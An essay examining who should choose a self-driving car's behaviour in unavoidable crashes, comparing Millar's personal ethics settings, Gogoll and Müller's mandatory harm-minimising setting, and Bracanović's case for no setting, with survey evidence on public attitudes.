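# Who should set a self-driving car's crash behaviour? Gogoll and Müller's mandatory ethics setting, personal settings and the "ethical knob"

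## What is an ethics setting, and why might the user be the one to choose it?

A self-driving car in trouble can usually just brake. But a pedestrian may step out too close for any car to stop in time, and hard braking may be the most dangerous move on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. A dilemma crash is a crash the car cannot avoid, in which every available manoeuvre harms or endangers someone, though the car may still be able to affect who that is.

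An ethics setting is a rule, chosen in advance, that determines whose safety the car favours in a dilemma crash. One rule always protects the people inside the car. Another keeps the expected number of deaths as low as possible. Suppose that swerving would certainly kill the car's only passenger, while driving straight on would give each of four people in the road a one-in-five chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 if the car drives straight on and 1 if it swerves, so under the death-minimising rule it stays on course. If each of the four instead has a one-in-two chance of dying, driving straight on would cause 2 expected deaths, so the car swerves and kills its passenger. Under the rule that protects occupants, it drives straight on in both cases. Better sensors would make the estimates more accurate, but someone would still have to choose the rule.

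Since about 2014, philosophers and lawyers have argued over who should decide how a self-driving car behaves in a crash. The philosopher Jason Millar wants users to choose, an arrangement now called a personal ethics setting (PES). Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want the law to require the same harm-minimising setting in every car, a mandatory ethics setting (MES). In *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose an "ethical knob" for the passenger to turn. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for leaving such settings out altogether.

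### Deciding before the crash

A human driver in a dilemma crash has a second or two to react. If she panics and steers into oncoming traffic, the result may be terrible, but she is unlikely to be prosecuted, because she had neither the time nor the information to do better. A programmer has both, so when software makes the same turn, it carries out a decision that someone made in advance, perhaps a year earlier, and could have made differently. Handing control to a human at the last moment does not put her in the position of a driver who was already steering, since some simulator experiments suggest that a distracted driver needs up to 40 seconds to understand what is happening.

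Patrick Lin, a philosopher who writes on robot ethics, argued in an essay carried by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society that differences between people and machines could justify a stricter licensing test for self-driving cars than for teenagers. A teenager can pass after about 40 minutes on the road because examiners presume that people can use judgement in situations the test didn't cover. A new kind of machine has no track record to support that presumption.

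So somebody decides beforehand, which raises the questions of what the car should do and who has the authority to decide. These are easy to confuse, but answering one doesn't settle the other. A person may be sure that a car should spare a child and still deny that a car company is entitled to impose that answer on its customers. Another person may have no idea what the car should do and still think the decision is clearly a matter for parliament.

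### The tunnel problem

Millar's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article for the robotics website Robohub, uses a thought experiment he called the tunnel problem to ask who should have the authority to decide how a self-driving car behaves in a crash. A self-driving car is carrying a passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car can drive straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

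Most people's first thought is that programming the car is the designers' job. Millar's argument against leaving the answer to them runs roughly as follows:

1. The tunnel problem has no single right answer that a designer could find and apply to every such case.
2. For the passenger it is effectively an end-of-life decision, and so a deeply personal moral question.
3. Medical ethics leaves such questions, except in very special circumstances, to the individual whom they directly affect.
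4. Nothing about the tunnel problem makes it an exception. A designer who builds in one answer therefore treats the passenger paternalistically.

The argument depends mostly on its comparison with medicine. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether she wants resuscitation if her heart stops. Doctors may think her choice is a mistake, but they learn to respect it within reason. Treating her without her consent would be paternalism, which medicine regards as wrong because it takes away her autonomy. Millar calls the engineering equivalent "paternalism by design". He imagines passengers who would choose differently. A very old woman might always sacrifice herself for a child, a devoted animal lover might steer into the wall to spare a deer, and perhaps most people would not swerve. He considers all these choices reasonable.

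The claim that no right answer exists is less well supported. Millar observes that the case is very hard, and in a shorter version for The Conversation he adds that any one-size-fits-all solution would be arbitrary, but a hard question can still have a right answer. Disagreement about the tunnel case doesn't establish much either, because the case mixes several issues. Lawlor (2021) sets it aside in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* because it pits a passenger against a pedestrian but also makes the pedestrian a child who trips, which brings in age, luck and responsibility for being in the road. Two people who answer differently may be reacting to different features of the story.

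Millar (2015) developed the argument in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, an academic article that starts from the common view that tools are morally neutral, so only designers and users can be judged morally. The title suggests that a technology can also act as a proxy, which in medicine is a person who makes decisions for a patient who cannot make them herself. A car that reaches the tunnel with an answer already in its software is in a similar position, because it carries out a moral decision on the passenger's behalf. The passenger can then reasonably want to know whose decision it is.

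Letting users choose may also protect their integrity. In *The Tunnel Problem*, a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp reports Millar's view that a preset answer would "alienate" users from their moral convictions. The word recalls the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who objected in the 1970s that utilitarianism can require a person to drop the commitments that make her life her own whenever keeping them would lead to worse consequences overall. If a passenger believes she should never save herself at a child's expense, and her car does exactly that for her, she has some grounds for saying that it has overridden more than a consumer preference.

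Millar does not think users should choose everything. Crisp notes that Millar thinks it would be absurd to let someone pick a program that swerves only to avoid males. In the Robohub article, Millar also concedes that asking for the user's input in every scenario would unreasonably hinder a technology that should reduce crashes overall. He again borrows from medicine, where staff seek explicit consent for serious interventions and assume it for trivial ones. Designers would first identify which of their choices are paternalistic, then judge which of those are serious enough to put to the user.

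### What readers said in 2014

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot ethics, put the tunnel problem to Robohub's readers with Millar's help and published the results in *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* About 113 people replied, 93 of them men. Of these, 64% wanted the car to go straight and kill the child, and 36% wanted it to swerve and kill them as its passenger. Nearly half (48%) found the question easy, with about the same share in each group. Asked who should determine the car's response, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers, and 12% the manufacturer or designer.

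Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) published people's reasons a week later. Among those who would go straight, the most common reason (32%) was that the child was at fault for being there, and another 20% thought a car should always put its passengers first. "I bought the car. It should protect me," one wrote. Among those who would swerve, 36% gave altruistic reasons, and 11% held that passengers accept the risk when they get in. Over half of the reasons for letting the passenger decide concerned freedom over matters of life and death. Those who wanted lawmakers to decide cited impartiality, democratic legitimacy, or having all cars behave the same way.

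The percentages are weak evidence. The respondents were readers of a robotics site who chose to take part, and the invitation to vote appeared in an article arguing that passengers should decide. Even in a random sample of 113 people, the 11-point lead of passengers over lawmakers would be within the sampling error for such a gap, which is about 16 points. The question also asked everyone to answer as the passenger, and nobody answered as the child or the child's parent. A poll can show whom people would like to have moral authority over the decision, but not who has it. The only clear result is the low support for manufacturers, which fits Millar's complaint about designers better than it fits his remedy. He seems to have noticed the rival remedy of letting lawmakers decide, as he says in Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars* that the support for lawmakers "really surprised"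 him. Some of the respondents who chose lawmakers wanted predictable behaviour, and others wanted someone else to make the decision for them.

### Who answers for the choice

That wish to be rid of the decision bears on an objection from Lin. He argues that an adjustable setting shifts the problem of responsibility to the user rather than removing it. Because the user picks the setting ahead of time, knowing roughly what it will do, an injury that follows from it begins to look premeditated. An owner who selects "protect me" in the showroom and whose car kills a child two years later would get less sympathy than a driver who froze at the wheel, because the owner chose the outcome in advance.

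*Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* (The Conversation, 2014) reports that Lin would leave car makers to create a code of ethical conduct. The article adds that governments could regulate if the code proved inadequate, and could limit the makers' liability as they did for vaccine makers. But it leans towards letting users choose the settings, because it regards tools as extensions of their users, who are therefore responsible for the consequences anyway.

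The charge of premeditation seems right, but it doesn't apply only to users. A company that ships ten thousand cars with one fixed rule has also foreseen what the rule will do, and so has a legislature that writes the rule into law. Lin's objection does show that choosing places a burden on the user. Millar's analogy partly answers this, since a patient who refuses treatment also takes on responsibility for what follows, and nobody concludes that the doctor should have chosen for her. But someone has usually explained the consequences to the patient, which may not be true for a car buyer working through a settings menu. Users would need to give something like informed consent before they could fairly bear the same responsibility.

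### A range of permissible settings

Crisp's own objection starts from Millar's ban on sexist settings. He asks why people's moral commitments should count only within a certain range if those commitments are what entitle them to choose. He finds it simpler to suppose that the tunnel problem has a right answer that nobody knows. On this view, we know enough to rule out sexist settings, but we should let individuals choose among the rest because we don't know which is right. Crisp therefore supports the same policy as Millar without relying on the premise that moral commitments entitle people to choose.

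I don't think this refutes Millar.

A question can have many wrong answers and still have more than one right answer, as the choice of a career does. But the objection does expose a gap, because someone other than the user has to set the limits on permissible settings and enforce them on every car. The most important decision is then whether those limits allow a setting that always protects the occupants, and under Millar's scheme the passenger would not make that decision either.

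Crisp then adds an argument against personal choice, influenced by the philosopher Will MacAskill's work on moral uncertainty. If the driver of an ordinary car drives on into the child, some people will call it unjust killing, and others will say she may save herself. Hardly anyone will say she does wrong if she swerves and dies. A driver who wants to minimise her chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve. Crisp applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars and concludes that, other things equal, they should kill their users rather than innocent people in the road. He makes an exception for someone who steps out deliberately to force a car off the road. He suggests that if cars could not tell such a person from an innocent one, perhaps they should all carry straight on.

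Readers commenting under the Oxford Uehiro Centre post found a weakness in Crisp's argument. Few people condemn a driver who swerves, because the life she gives up is her own. If a manufacturer's software makes that choice for her, it is no longer self-sacrifice, and one reader asked what we would say if the passenger were also a child. Crisp's argument may well show which setting a passenger should pick, but it does much less to show that anyone else may pick it for her, and on that point Millar's concern for consent still stands.

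### The child's consent

Consent is also the most serious problem for the medical analogy. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, but a passenger who tells the car to drive straight on risks the life of a child who hasn't agreed to it. Another reader of Crisp's post thought the proper comparison was two patients who need the same organ, with the doctors letting one of them decide who gets it. Most people in that position would keep it for themselves. The reader concluded that when two lives are at stake, neither party should decide alone, and he took this to imply government regulation. He also pointed out that a taxi company might choose the setting, risking only other people's lives.

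Medical ethics itself supports the objection. Lawlor imagines a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy young man without his consent. The procedure has a 10% chance of injuring him, and the injury would have a 10% chance of killing him, so his risk of death is 1%. Lawlor thinks law and medical codes clearly forbid the surgeon from going ahead. If a surgeon may not impose a 1% risk of death on one person to save five others, medical ethics can hardly be the model for letting a passenger impose near-certain death on a child to save herself. The philosopher John Harris similarly said in a conference talk that drivers are not entitled to impose risk or death on innocent road users whenever the alternative carries even the slightest risk to themselves. Gogoll and Müller, whose own argument is based on how one driver's choice affects everyone else, also doubt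 the medical analogy.

The analogy holds if the passenger picks the wall, because she is then deciding about her own death, much as a patient does who declines resuscitation. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let her do that, but it doesn't give her a similar right to pick the child's death. However, a rule that always sends the car into the wall would kill a passenger who may not have consented either, unless getting into the car counts as consent, as some of the poll's respondents thought.

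Millar replied beneath Crisp's post that he had devised the tunnel problem to point out limits to engineers' moral authority, and that it was "most definitely not my intent" simply to let owners override safety settings for their own benefit. This narrows what he is defending but does not change the child's position. He referred readers to his 2015 article for the fuller argument. By 2017 he was setting out the considerations for and against several kinds of ethics settings, to help engineers and policymakers decide among them.

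Even if designers lack the authority to decide, it need not pass to the passenger. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* is an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". One can agree with that and still want the decision made in public. *Self-driving cars the first potentially deadly robots*, a 2015 opinion piece in Fortune, proposed that car companies work with institutional review boards like those that oversee medical research, with members drawn from the companies, the public, government, law and ethics. Someone on such a board could at least represent the child's interests.

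## Why do Gogoll and Müller want one setting for every car?

Gogoll and Müller also want the decision made in public. Their argument is that passengers themselves would be safer if none of them could choose, not that someone has to speak for the child. Jan Gogoll has worked on behavioural economics and ethics at bidt, a digital research institute in Munich, and Julian Müller heads the political philosophy section at the University of Graz. Their paper appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2017.

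Gogoll and Müller take the case for a PES seriously. People disagree about what a car should do in a dilemma crash, and no argument seems likely to settle the question soon. Liberal societies usually deal with moral disagreement by letting each person decide for herself. A Catholic and an atheist can live on the same street without agreeing about God, because neither one's way of life burdens the other much. Similarly, each passenger could set her car according to her own conscience, and neither the government nor a car company would have to claim a moral authority it may not have. This argument supports Millar's policy without relying on his comparison between passengers and patients.

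In traffic, though, one person's choice of setting affects other people. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, seminar slides on the paper, lists three features that Gogoll and Müller want in a model of this choice. The choice is strategic, because how well a setting protects one person depends on the settings other people pick. It is repeated, because people travel every day. And the same person may be in the car that selects a victim on one trip and be the victim on another. The tunnel problem has none of these features, since its passenger and child meet only once and can never swap places.

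### A prisoner's dilemma on the road

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model for choices of this kind. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both testify, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* applies the model to self-driving cars and classes it as a social dilemma, in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it.

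On the road, the two options are a selfish setting, which always protects the car's own occupants, and a moral setting, which sacrifices them when that saves more people. In Gogoll and Müller's example, a car carrying two people and a car carrying one get into a dilemma crash in which everyone in one car will die and everyone in the other will live. Under an MES, the person travelling alone always dies, so there is 1 death. If every setting is selfish, the car whose setting decides the outcome saves its own occupants. Half the time that car carries one person, and two people die. The other half it carries two people, and one person dies, so the average is 1.5 deaths.

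Pan attributes these two totals, 1 and 1.5, to the paper. The working above and the individual risks below are a reconstruction that assumes each person is equally likely to be in any seat and either car is equally likely to be the one that decides.

Gogoll and Müller imagine a road user, Johanna, whose setting usually makes no difference. If she is in the fuller car, a selfish and a moral setting both save the two people in it, and if the other car decides, her setting has no effect. Her setting matters only when she is alone, which happens in a third of dilemma crashes, and her car decides, which happens in half of those. Her choice therefore affects one dilemma crash in six. In that crash, she dies under the moral setting and the other two die under the selfish one. Her overall risk of dying, given that she is in a dilemma crash, is as follows.

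| | The other two are moral | The other two are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna is moral** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna is selfish** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Switching to the selfish setting cuts her risk by 1/6 in both columns, but it adds 1/6 to the risk of each of the other two. If all three switch, each person's own switch lowers her risk by 1/6 and the other two switches raise it by 2/6, so everyone's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Each person therefore has a reason to choose the selfish setting whatever the others do, even though all three would be safer if nobody could choose it.

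How many lives an MES saves depends on how unevenly people are spread across cars. If each car carried one person, one person would die under any setting, so the MES would save nobody. If a car carrying one person met a car carrying four, the MES would lead to 1 death and selfish settings to an average of 2.5.

### Why Gogoll and Müller turn to the law

Some people would choose a moral setting at first anyway. Gogoll and Müller think they would give it up once they saw that selfish road users were taking advantage of them. In the end nobody would be willing to sacrifice herself to save more people, and more people would die on the roads than necessary.

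Repetition can sometimes rescue cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who meet again can punish each other for cheating. But most road users never meet again, they can't see which setting a passing car has, and people killed in a crash, who would have the most reason to retaliate, can't do so. Gogoll and Müller cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that look after shared fisheries and pastures without much help from the state. Successful communities tend to know who their members are, monitor one another and penalise people who break the rules. Drivers in a large city could hardly do any of this informally.

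Gogoll and Müller give two reasons to doubt that car makers would agree on a common setting among themselves. Important manufacturers are scattered around the world, which makes any industry-wide standard hard to reach. This standard would also go against what customers want, so a company that left the agreement could advertise that its cars always put the buyer first.

Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to prescribe the setting through a standard that binds manufacturers directly, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021) comes to a similar conclusion about free choice. It adds that if cars could respond to people's demographic features, owners would program them to save people like themselves, or more likely their own families, which would harm minorities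 and raise the number of deaths.

However, the prisoner's dilemma is an argument against selfish settings, which isn't quite an argument for a single setting. A law could forbid any setting that favours a car's occupants over a larger number of other people and leave the rest to the user. Johanna could then no longer gain at the others' expense, but an old woman travelling alone could still tell her car to hit the wall rather than one child. Millar could accept much of this. Gogoll and Müller would need another reason, such as making cars predictable, to take away the old woman's choice too.

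### Is it really in everyone's interest?

The claim that an MES is good for everyone assumes that people are sometimes the lone person in a crash and sometimes part of the larger group. Suppose a man always rides alone, and the other car in his dilemma crashes always has two people in it. Under the MES he dies every time. If all settings are selfish, he dies only when the other car controls the outcome, which is half the time. In crashes of one person against two, the MES is therefore worse for anyone who is the lone person more than half the time. On average people are in that position only a third of the time, but many commuters who drive alone could be in it more than half the time if they mostly meet cars carrying families.

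Gogoll and Müller touch on this when they ask whether an MES would encourage people to share cars to make themselves less likely targets. They think more car sharing wouldn't be bad, and that people are very unlikely to start paying others to ride with them for protection. They're probably right about the paid companions, since dilemma crashes are so rare. But if a companion makes a passenger safer, people who travel alone bear more of the risk, and some of them can't avoid travelling alone.

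Whether this defeats the argument depends on the kind of agreement Gogoll and Müller have in mind. They call their approach contractarian, meaning it justifies a rule by showing that the people living under it would have reason to agree to it. The lone commuter has a reason to refuse if people know their own travel habits when they make the agreement. But if they make it behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be, all of them should accept, because a risk of 1/3 is better than a risk of 1/2.

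But *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022) uses the veil to defend personal settings instead. It assumes that people behind the veil would pick the policy that saves the most lives, and argues that a compulsory setting might put people off self-driving cars altogether.

A later paper by Müller and Gogoll makes the commuter's complaint harder to dismiss. *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020) argues for banning human drivers from regular traffic once self-driving cars are significantly safer. One premise is that people do not accept more than a negligible risk from others without some form of compensation. An MES compensates most people for the risk it imposes by protecting them on other trips, but the commuter who always rides alone gets no such protection. The paper doesn't press the case for an MES, and a note sets aside whether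 it would be morally desirable to let everyone choose an ethics setting.

Pedestrians fit the model even less well, because they have no setting. Johanna and the other passengers can each give up an advantage in return for the same from everyone else, but a person who only walks has nothing to give up. She would do at least as well under an MES as under selfish settings in every crash, and often better, while a person who only rides may do worse. Car users bargaining purely for their own safety would have little reason to include pedestrians in the agreement unless they expected to be on foot a good part of the time themselves.

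Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" covers pedestrians or only people in vehicles, and whether everyone counts equally regardless of age. These are large gaps in a rule meant for every car on the road. If pedestrians don't count, the law would require the car in the tunnel problem to drive on, even if ten children were in the entrance. If pedestrians count equally, the original case with one child is a choice between one life and another, and the maxim doesn't settle it. It would need a separate rule for ties, and people would disagree about that rule for the same reasons as before.

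Finally, the argument assumes that people choose their settings only to keep themselves alive. In the one crash in six where Johanna's choice matters, the selfish setting saves her and kills two strangers. She would choose it only if she valued a stranger's life less than half as much as her own. Plenty of people might feel that way, particularly with a child in the back seat, but the dilemma then depends on their preferences, not just on the structure of traffic. In a representative German survey, Krügel found participants willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the dilemma may be milder when the choice is about risks rather than certain death. If enough people are like that, an MES would have less to correct. But Gogoll and Müller's argument doesn't need everyone to be selfish, because each person who is adds to the danger for others.

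### The case for no setting at all

The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović thinks neither the user nor the state should make this choice. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* presents the problem as a trilemma between a personal ethics setting, a mandatory ethics setting and no ethics setting. He tests the first two against Kantian ethics, which forbids treating a person merely as a means to someone else's ends, and utilitarianism, which counts everyone's interests impartially. He concludes that both settings fail both tests.

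He assumes that most people with a PES would set it selfishly. Utilitarians should reject such a setting because it is partial. He also agrees with Gogoll and Müller that it would lead to more deaths. Another problem is that it uses other people in ways they haven't agreed to. A customer uses a delivery driver as a means to get a pizza, but the driver has agreed to that and earns a wage. Nobody can presume that the driver would also agree to be run over so that the customer's car avoids hitting the back of a truck.

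A mandatory ethics setting (MES) is impartial, but Bracanović objects that it takes a life-or-death decision away from the individual when her own judgement may matter most. It also sacrifices some people for a greater number without asking them, much as the German ethics commission warned. He thinks this would be just as much a problem if humans made the decision. He imagines a committee of experts who can freeze time just before a crash and debate whom to kill. If the experts didn't consult the people in the crash, they too would be using those people merely as means.

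His utilitarian objection to an MES is more surprising, because he concedes that an MES would save more lives than either alternative. He compares it to doctors killing a healthy man for his organs to save five patients, a case similar to that of Lawlor's surgeon. Most utilitarians oppose such killings, because people would be afraid to go to hospital if they knew about them.

In 1975 John Harris imagined a fairer version, the "survival lottery". Everyone gets a number, and when transplants could save two or more patients but no organs are available, a computer randomly picks a healthy person to be killed for their organs. No doctor chooses the victim, and more people survive, but the terror would remain. Bracanović thinks an MES would work similarly. A woman would be killed because she crossed a certain street at a certain moment and happened to be in the smaller group. The hospital case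 needs a string of coincidences, whereas nearly everybody is in or near traffic every day. He expects the fear to be worse if the cars also took account of people's age, profession or criminal record, and used machine learning that nobody could explain to the public.

Gogoll and Müller could reply as contractarians. If an MES lowers everyone's risk, everyone has a reason to accept it, and it is hard to say that it uses people merely as means. It should also reduce fear, since people already live with ordinary road deaths without much dread. Bracanović considers a similar reply and answers that one could defend the survival lottery in the same way, because it too would improve everyone's chances, yet people would still find it frightening and wrong. He adds that people may care less about statistics, perhaps irrationally, than about making their own decisions or protecting their families.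 He responds to the suggestion that citizens could vote to give up some autonomy for safety by saying that a majority can be mistaken, as it can about capital punishment.

The point about voting doesn't affect Gogoll and Müller's argument, because they claim that each person benefits, not just that most people would vote for the rule. The point about the lottery is harder to answer. The natural reply is that the lottery kills someone who was in no danger, whereas in the example with two cars, someone in one of them will die anyway. This seems right for people already caught up in the crash, but it doesn't help if a car could save its three passengers by mounting the pavement and killing a woman standing there. She is as safe as the healthy man in the hospital until the car turns towards her. So the contractarian can defend minimising deaths among people whom the crash already threatens, but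 has a much weaker case for killing bystanders to save them.

Bracanović's claim about fear is also weaker than it looks. He says he is pointing out a conceptual similarity, not predicting how people would react. But a utilitarian objection needs the prediction, because if people would not be afraid, there is no bad consequence to count. Cars without a setting would also kill people who happened to be in the wrong place, though without selecting them. Anyone who thinks that selection makes the difference is relying on the Kantian objection again.

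He prefers cars with no setting because he ranks them second at preventing deaths, ahead of cars with a PES, and thinks they do no comparable moral damage. The ranking is doubtful. A car without a setting still has to do something, so suppose it brakes in its lane and chance determines which side dies. In the example with three people, one person dies half the time and two die the other half. That averages 1.5 deaths, the same as when everyone is selfish, because neither policy depends on how many people are on each side.

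When pedestrians are involved, leaving the outcome to chance can kill more or fewer people than a selfish setting would. If either one passenger or two pedestrians must die, two people die under a selfish setting and an average of 1.5 die if the outcome is left to chance. If either two passengers or one pedestrian must die, one person dies under the selfish setting and the average for chance is still 1.5. So removing the settings saves more lives than selfish settings only if people outside the car tend to outnumber those inside.

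Bracanović also asks why anyone should give up the extra lives that a setting could save. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-driving cars without settings would eliminate 80% of road deaths and that settings would eliminate the other 20%. He replies that how one saves lives matters too, and that people widely reject torturing kidnappers or paying ransoms even where doing so would save someone. His figures overstate what settings could do, since in many dilemma crashes somebody dies whatever the car does. In Gogoll and Müller's example the MES cuts deaths in these crashes by a third, so doing without settings would lose fewer lives than he is willing to accept.

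## Would people accept a mandatory setting, and would it save lives?

Gogoll and Müller predict that people who can choose a setting will choose a selfish one. Their remedy, a mandatory setting, also needs people to keep using self-driving cars after the law has taken the choice away. The best-known evidence on both points comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which appeared in the journal *Science* in June 2016. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid 25 cents each.

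In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer for how cars should behave was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved and was already strong at five.

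The third survey asked some of its 259 respondents to imagine being in the car with a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which repeats the exercise with language models instead of people, describes a version of the scenario in which twenty pedestrians suddenly appear on a bridge. The car can either run them over or break through the barrier and drown the two people inside. Even with a relative in the car, people on average rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

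In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the program that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves. Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma depends on this combination of attitudes, in which people want others to have the moral setting more than they want it themselves.

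The last two surveys are less favourable to a mandatory setting. In the fifth (376 people), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but counterproductive, because people who put off buying a safer car will keep having ordinary crashes. They add that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last.

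The law in the sixth survey also changed what the car would do to its owner, so the fall from 59 to 21 doesn't by itself show a dislike of government. In the third survey, which mentioned no law, the death-minimising car scored 31 points lower than the protective one, close to the 38-point fall in the sixth. This suggests that people were mostly refusing the setting itself, though the comparison is rough because the scenarios and samples differed. They had also just imagined dying because of the setting, whereas a real buyer would be weighing a very small chance of such a crash against a much larger chance of avoiding other ones.

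### Do people really want to minimise deaths?

Later surveys have found the same gap between what people approve of and what they want for themselves. The 2025 review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* describes an online study by Joo and Kim (2023) in which people rated cars that minimise deaths as more ethical but were more willing to use selfish ones and to pay extra for them.

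The finding that people approve of minimising deaths looks less secure. In Bonnefon's choices between passengers and pedestrians, the larger group was always outside the car, so a person who simply favoured pedestrians would have given many of the same answers as one who wanted to save the most lives. Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve*, separated these two motives by varying the size of each group from one to five people. They asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes about a rock that falls in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill people on a pedestrian crossing.

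In the basic version, respondents chose to kill the passengers 78% of the time. That share fell to 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89% when they were children. Across all versions, only 20% of respondents saved the larger group every time they could. With a single pedestrian on the road, the average respondent wanted the car to spare that person unless it carried about four passengers. So a law that counted every life equally would conflict with what many Swedes think is right, regardless of whether they would buy the car.

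Small changes in the question also affect people's answers. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, showed Americans pictures of one passenger and one pedestrian and asked which the car should kill. Most chose the passenger, whereas only 23% of Bonnefon's respondents approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian. People with up to 30 seconds to decide chose to kill the pedestrian 36.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for people with five seconds. The difference was smaller between people who imagined themselves in the car, who chose to kill the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, and those who imagined being the pedestrian, who did so 22.8% of the time.

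People can be fairly unselfish in a simulator too. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, gave 189 people in Germany four seconds to change lanes in virtual reality and found a "surprisingly high willingness to sacrifice themselves to save others". The participants were in no real danger. But if many people are willing to sacrifice themselves and still don't want to buy a car that would do it, they may be partly worried about their passengers.

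### The utility paradox

Kazuya Takaguchi and colleagues looked at both family and choice in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. They surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan in 2021 and early 2022. Respondents imagined that in ten years self-driving cars would cost the same as ordinary ones and have 90–94% fewer accidents. They first said how likely they were to buy one. Then they learned about three possible settings, to save the most people, to save the car's occupants or to save pedestrians, and picked the one they would want in their own car. Later, for each setting, they said how likely they were to buy a self-driving car if every car had it.

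| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to buy, before hearing about the settings | 74% | 82% |
| Likely to buy under the most popular single setting | 47% (save occupants) | 60% (save pedestrians) |
| Most popular setting when free to choose | Save the most (45.7%) | Save pedestrians (56.9%) |
| Would choose to save occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Would choose to save occupants if young family were often in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
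| Not likely to buy under any single setting | 23.1% | 21.1% |

At first, most people in the UK and Japan did not choose the selfish setting. When they imagined young family in the car, a majority in the UK chose it, and its share in Japan more than doubled but stayed below half. This supports Gogoll and Müller less than it seems to, because when respondents instead imagined that a young relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% in the UK and 74.3% in Japan chose to save pedestrians. A parent whose child both rides in the car and walks to school has reasons to make either choice.

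The drop in willingness to buy creates the utility paradox, the possibility that a life-saving setting leads to more deaths overall because it puts people off self-driving cars. As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads when everybody drives, and self-driving cars cut deaths by 90%, in proportion to the share of drivers who switch. If 77% switch, 307 people die. Suppose also that an MES prevents a third of the deaths that remain with self-driving cars, the proportion in Gogoll and Müller's example. This assumption is extremely generous, because it treats every remaining death as the result of a dilemma crash. If only 47% of drivers switch under the MES, 561 people die. The MES would save lives overall only if more than 74% switched, so losing three drivers in every hundred would cancel its whole benefit.

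The 77% is the share of UK respondents who were likely to buy a self-driving car under at least one of the three settings. Takaguchi and colleagues reason that a PES would put the most self-driving cars on the road, because each buyer could choose a setting she accepted. They therefore recommend one "at least in the first instance". They think utilitarians should support a PES because it saves lives, and liberals because it lets people act on their own values. Once self-driving cars had largely replaced ordinary ones, governments could switch to an MES that saves the most people.

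### Would choice bring the buyers back?

Takaguchi and colleagues never asked how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings, so they have to infer the gain from offering one. The 74% and 82% come from a question that respondents answered before the settings were described to them. In the UK, average willingness to buy then fell from 5.13 to 4.14, on a scale from 1 to 7, if every car saved the most people, and to 4.13 if every car saved its occupants. If people were mainly afraid that their own car would kill them, willingness to buy should have been clearly higher under the setting that protects occupants.

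One explanation is that any single setting disappoints the people who wanted a different one, in which case a PES would help. Another is that people became less keen on self-driving cars once they had to think about dilemma crashes. A PES wouldn't reassure them, and it might put more people off, because every buyer would have to decide whom her car should kill. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. It does count against the idea that governments should increase sales by requiring cars to protect their occupants. In the UK that setting attracted no more interest than saving the most people, and in Japan saving pedestrians was the most popular rule.

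The 77% figure has another problem. A British respondent who said she would buy a car that saved the most people was picturing roads on which every other car did the same. Under a PES, her neighbours' cars might save their own occupants at her expense. She might then switch to a selfish setting, as Gogoll and Müller expect, or decide not to buy the car. A survey that asks each person once, about a fixed situation, can't show what people would do after seeing what others chose.

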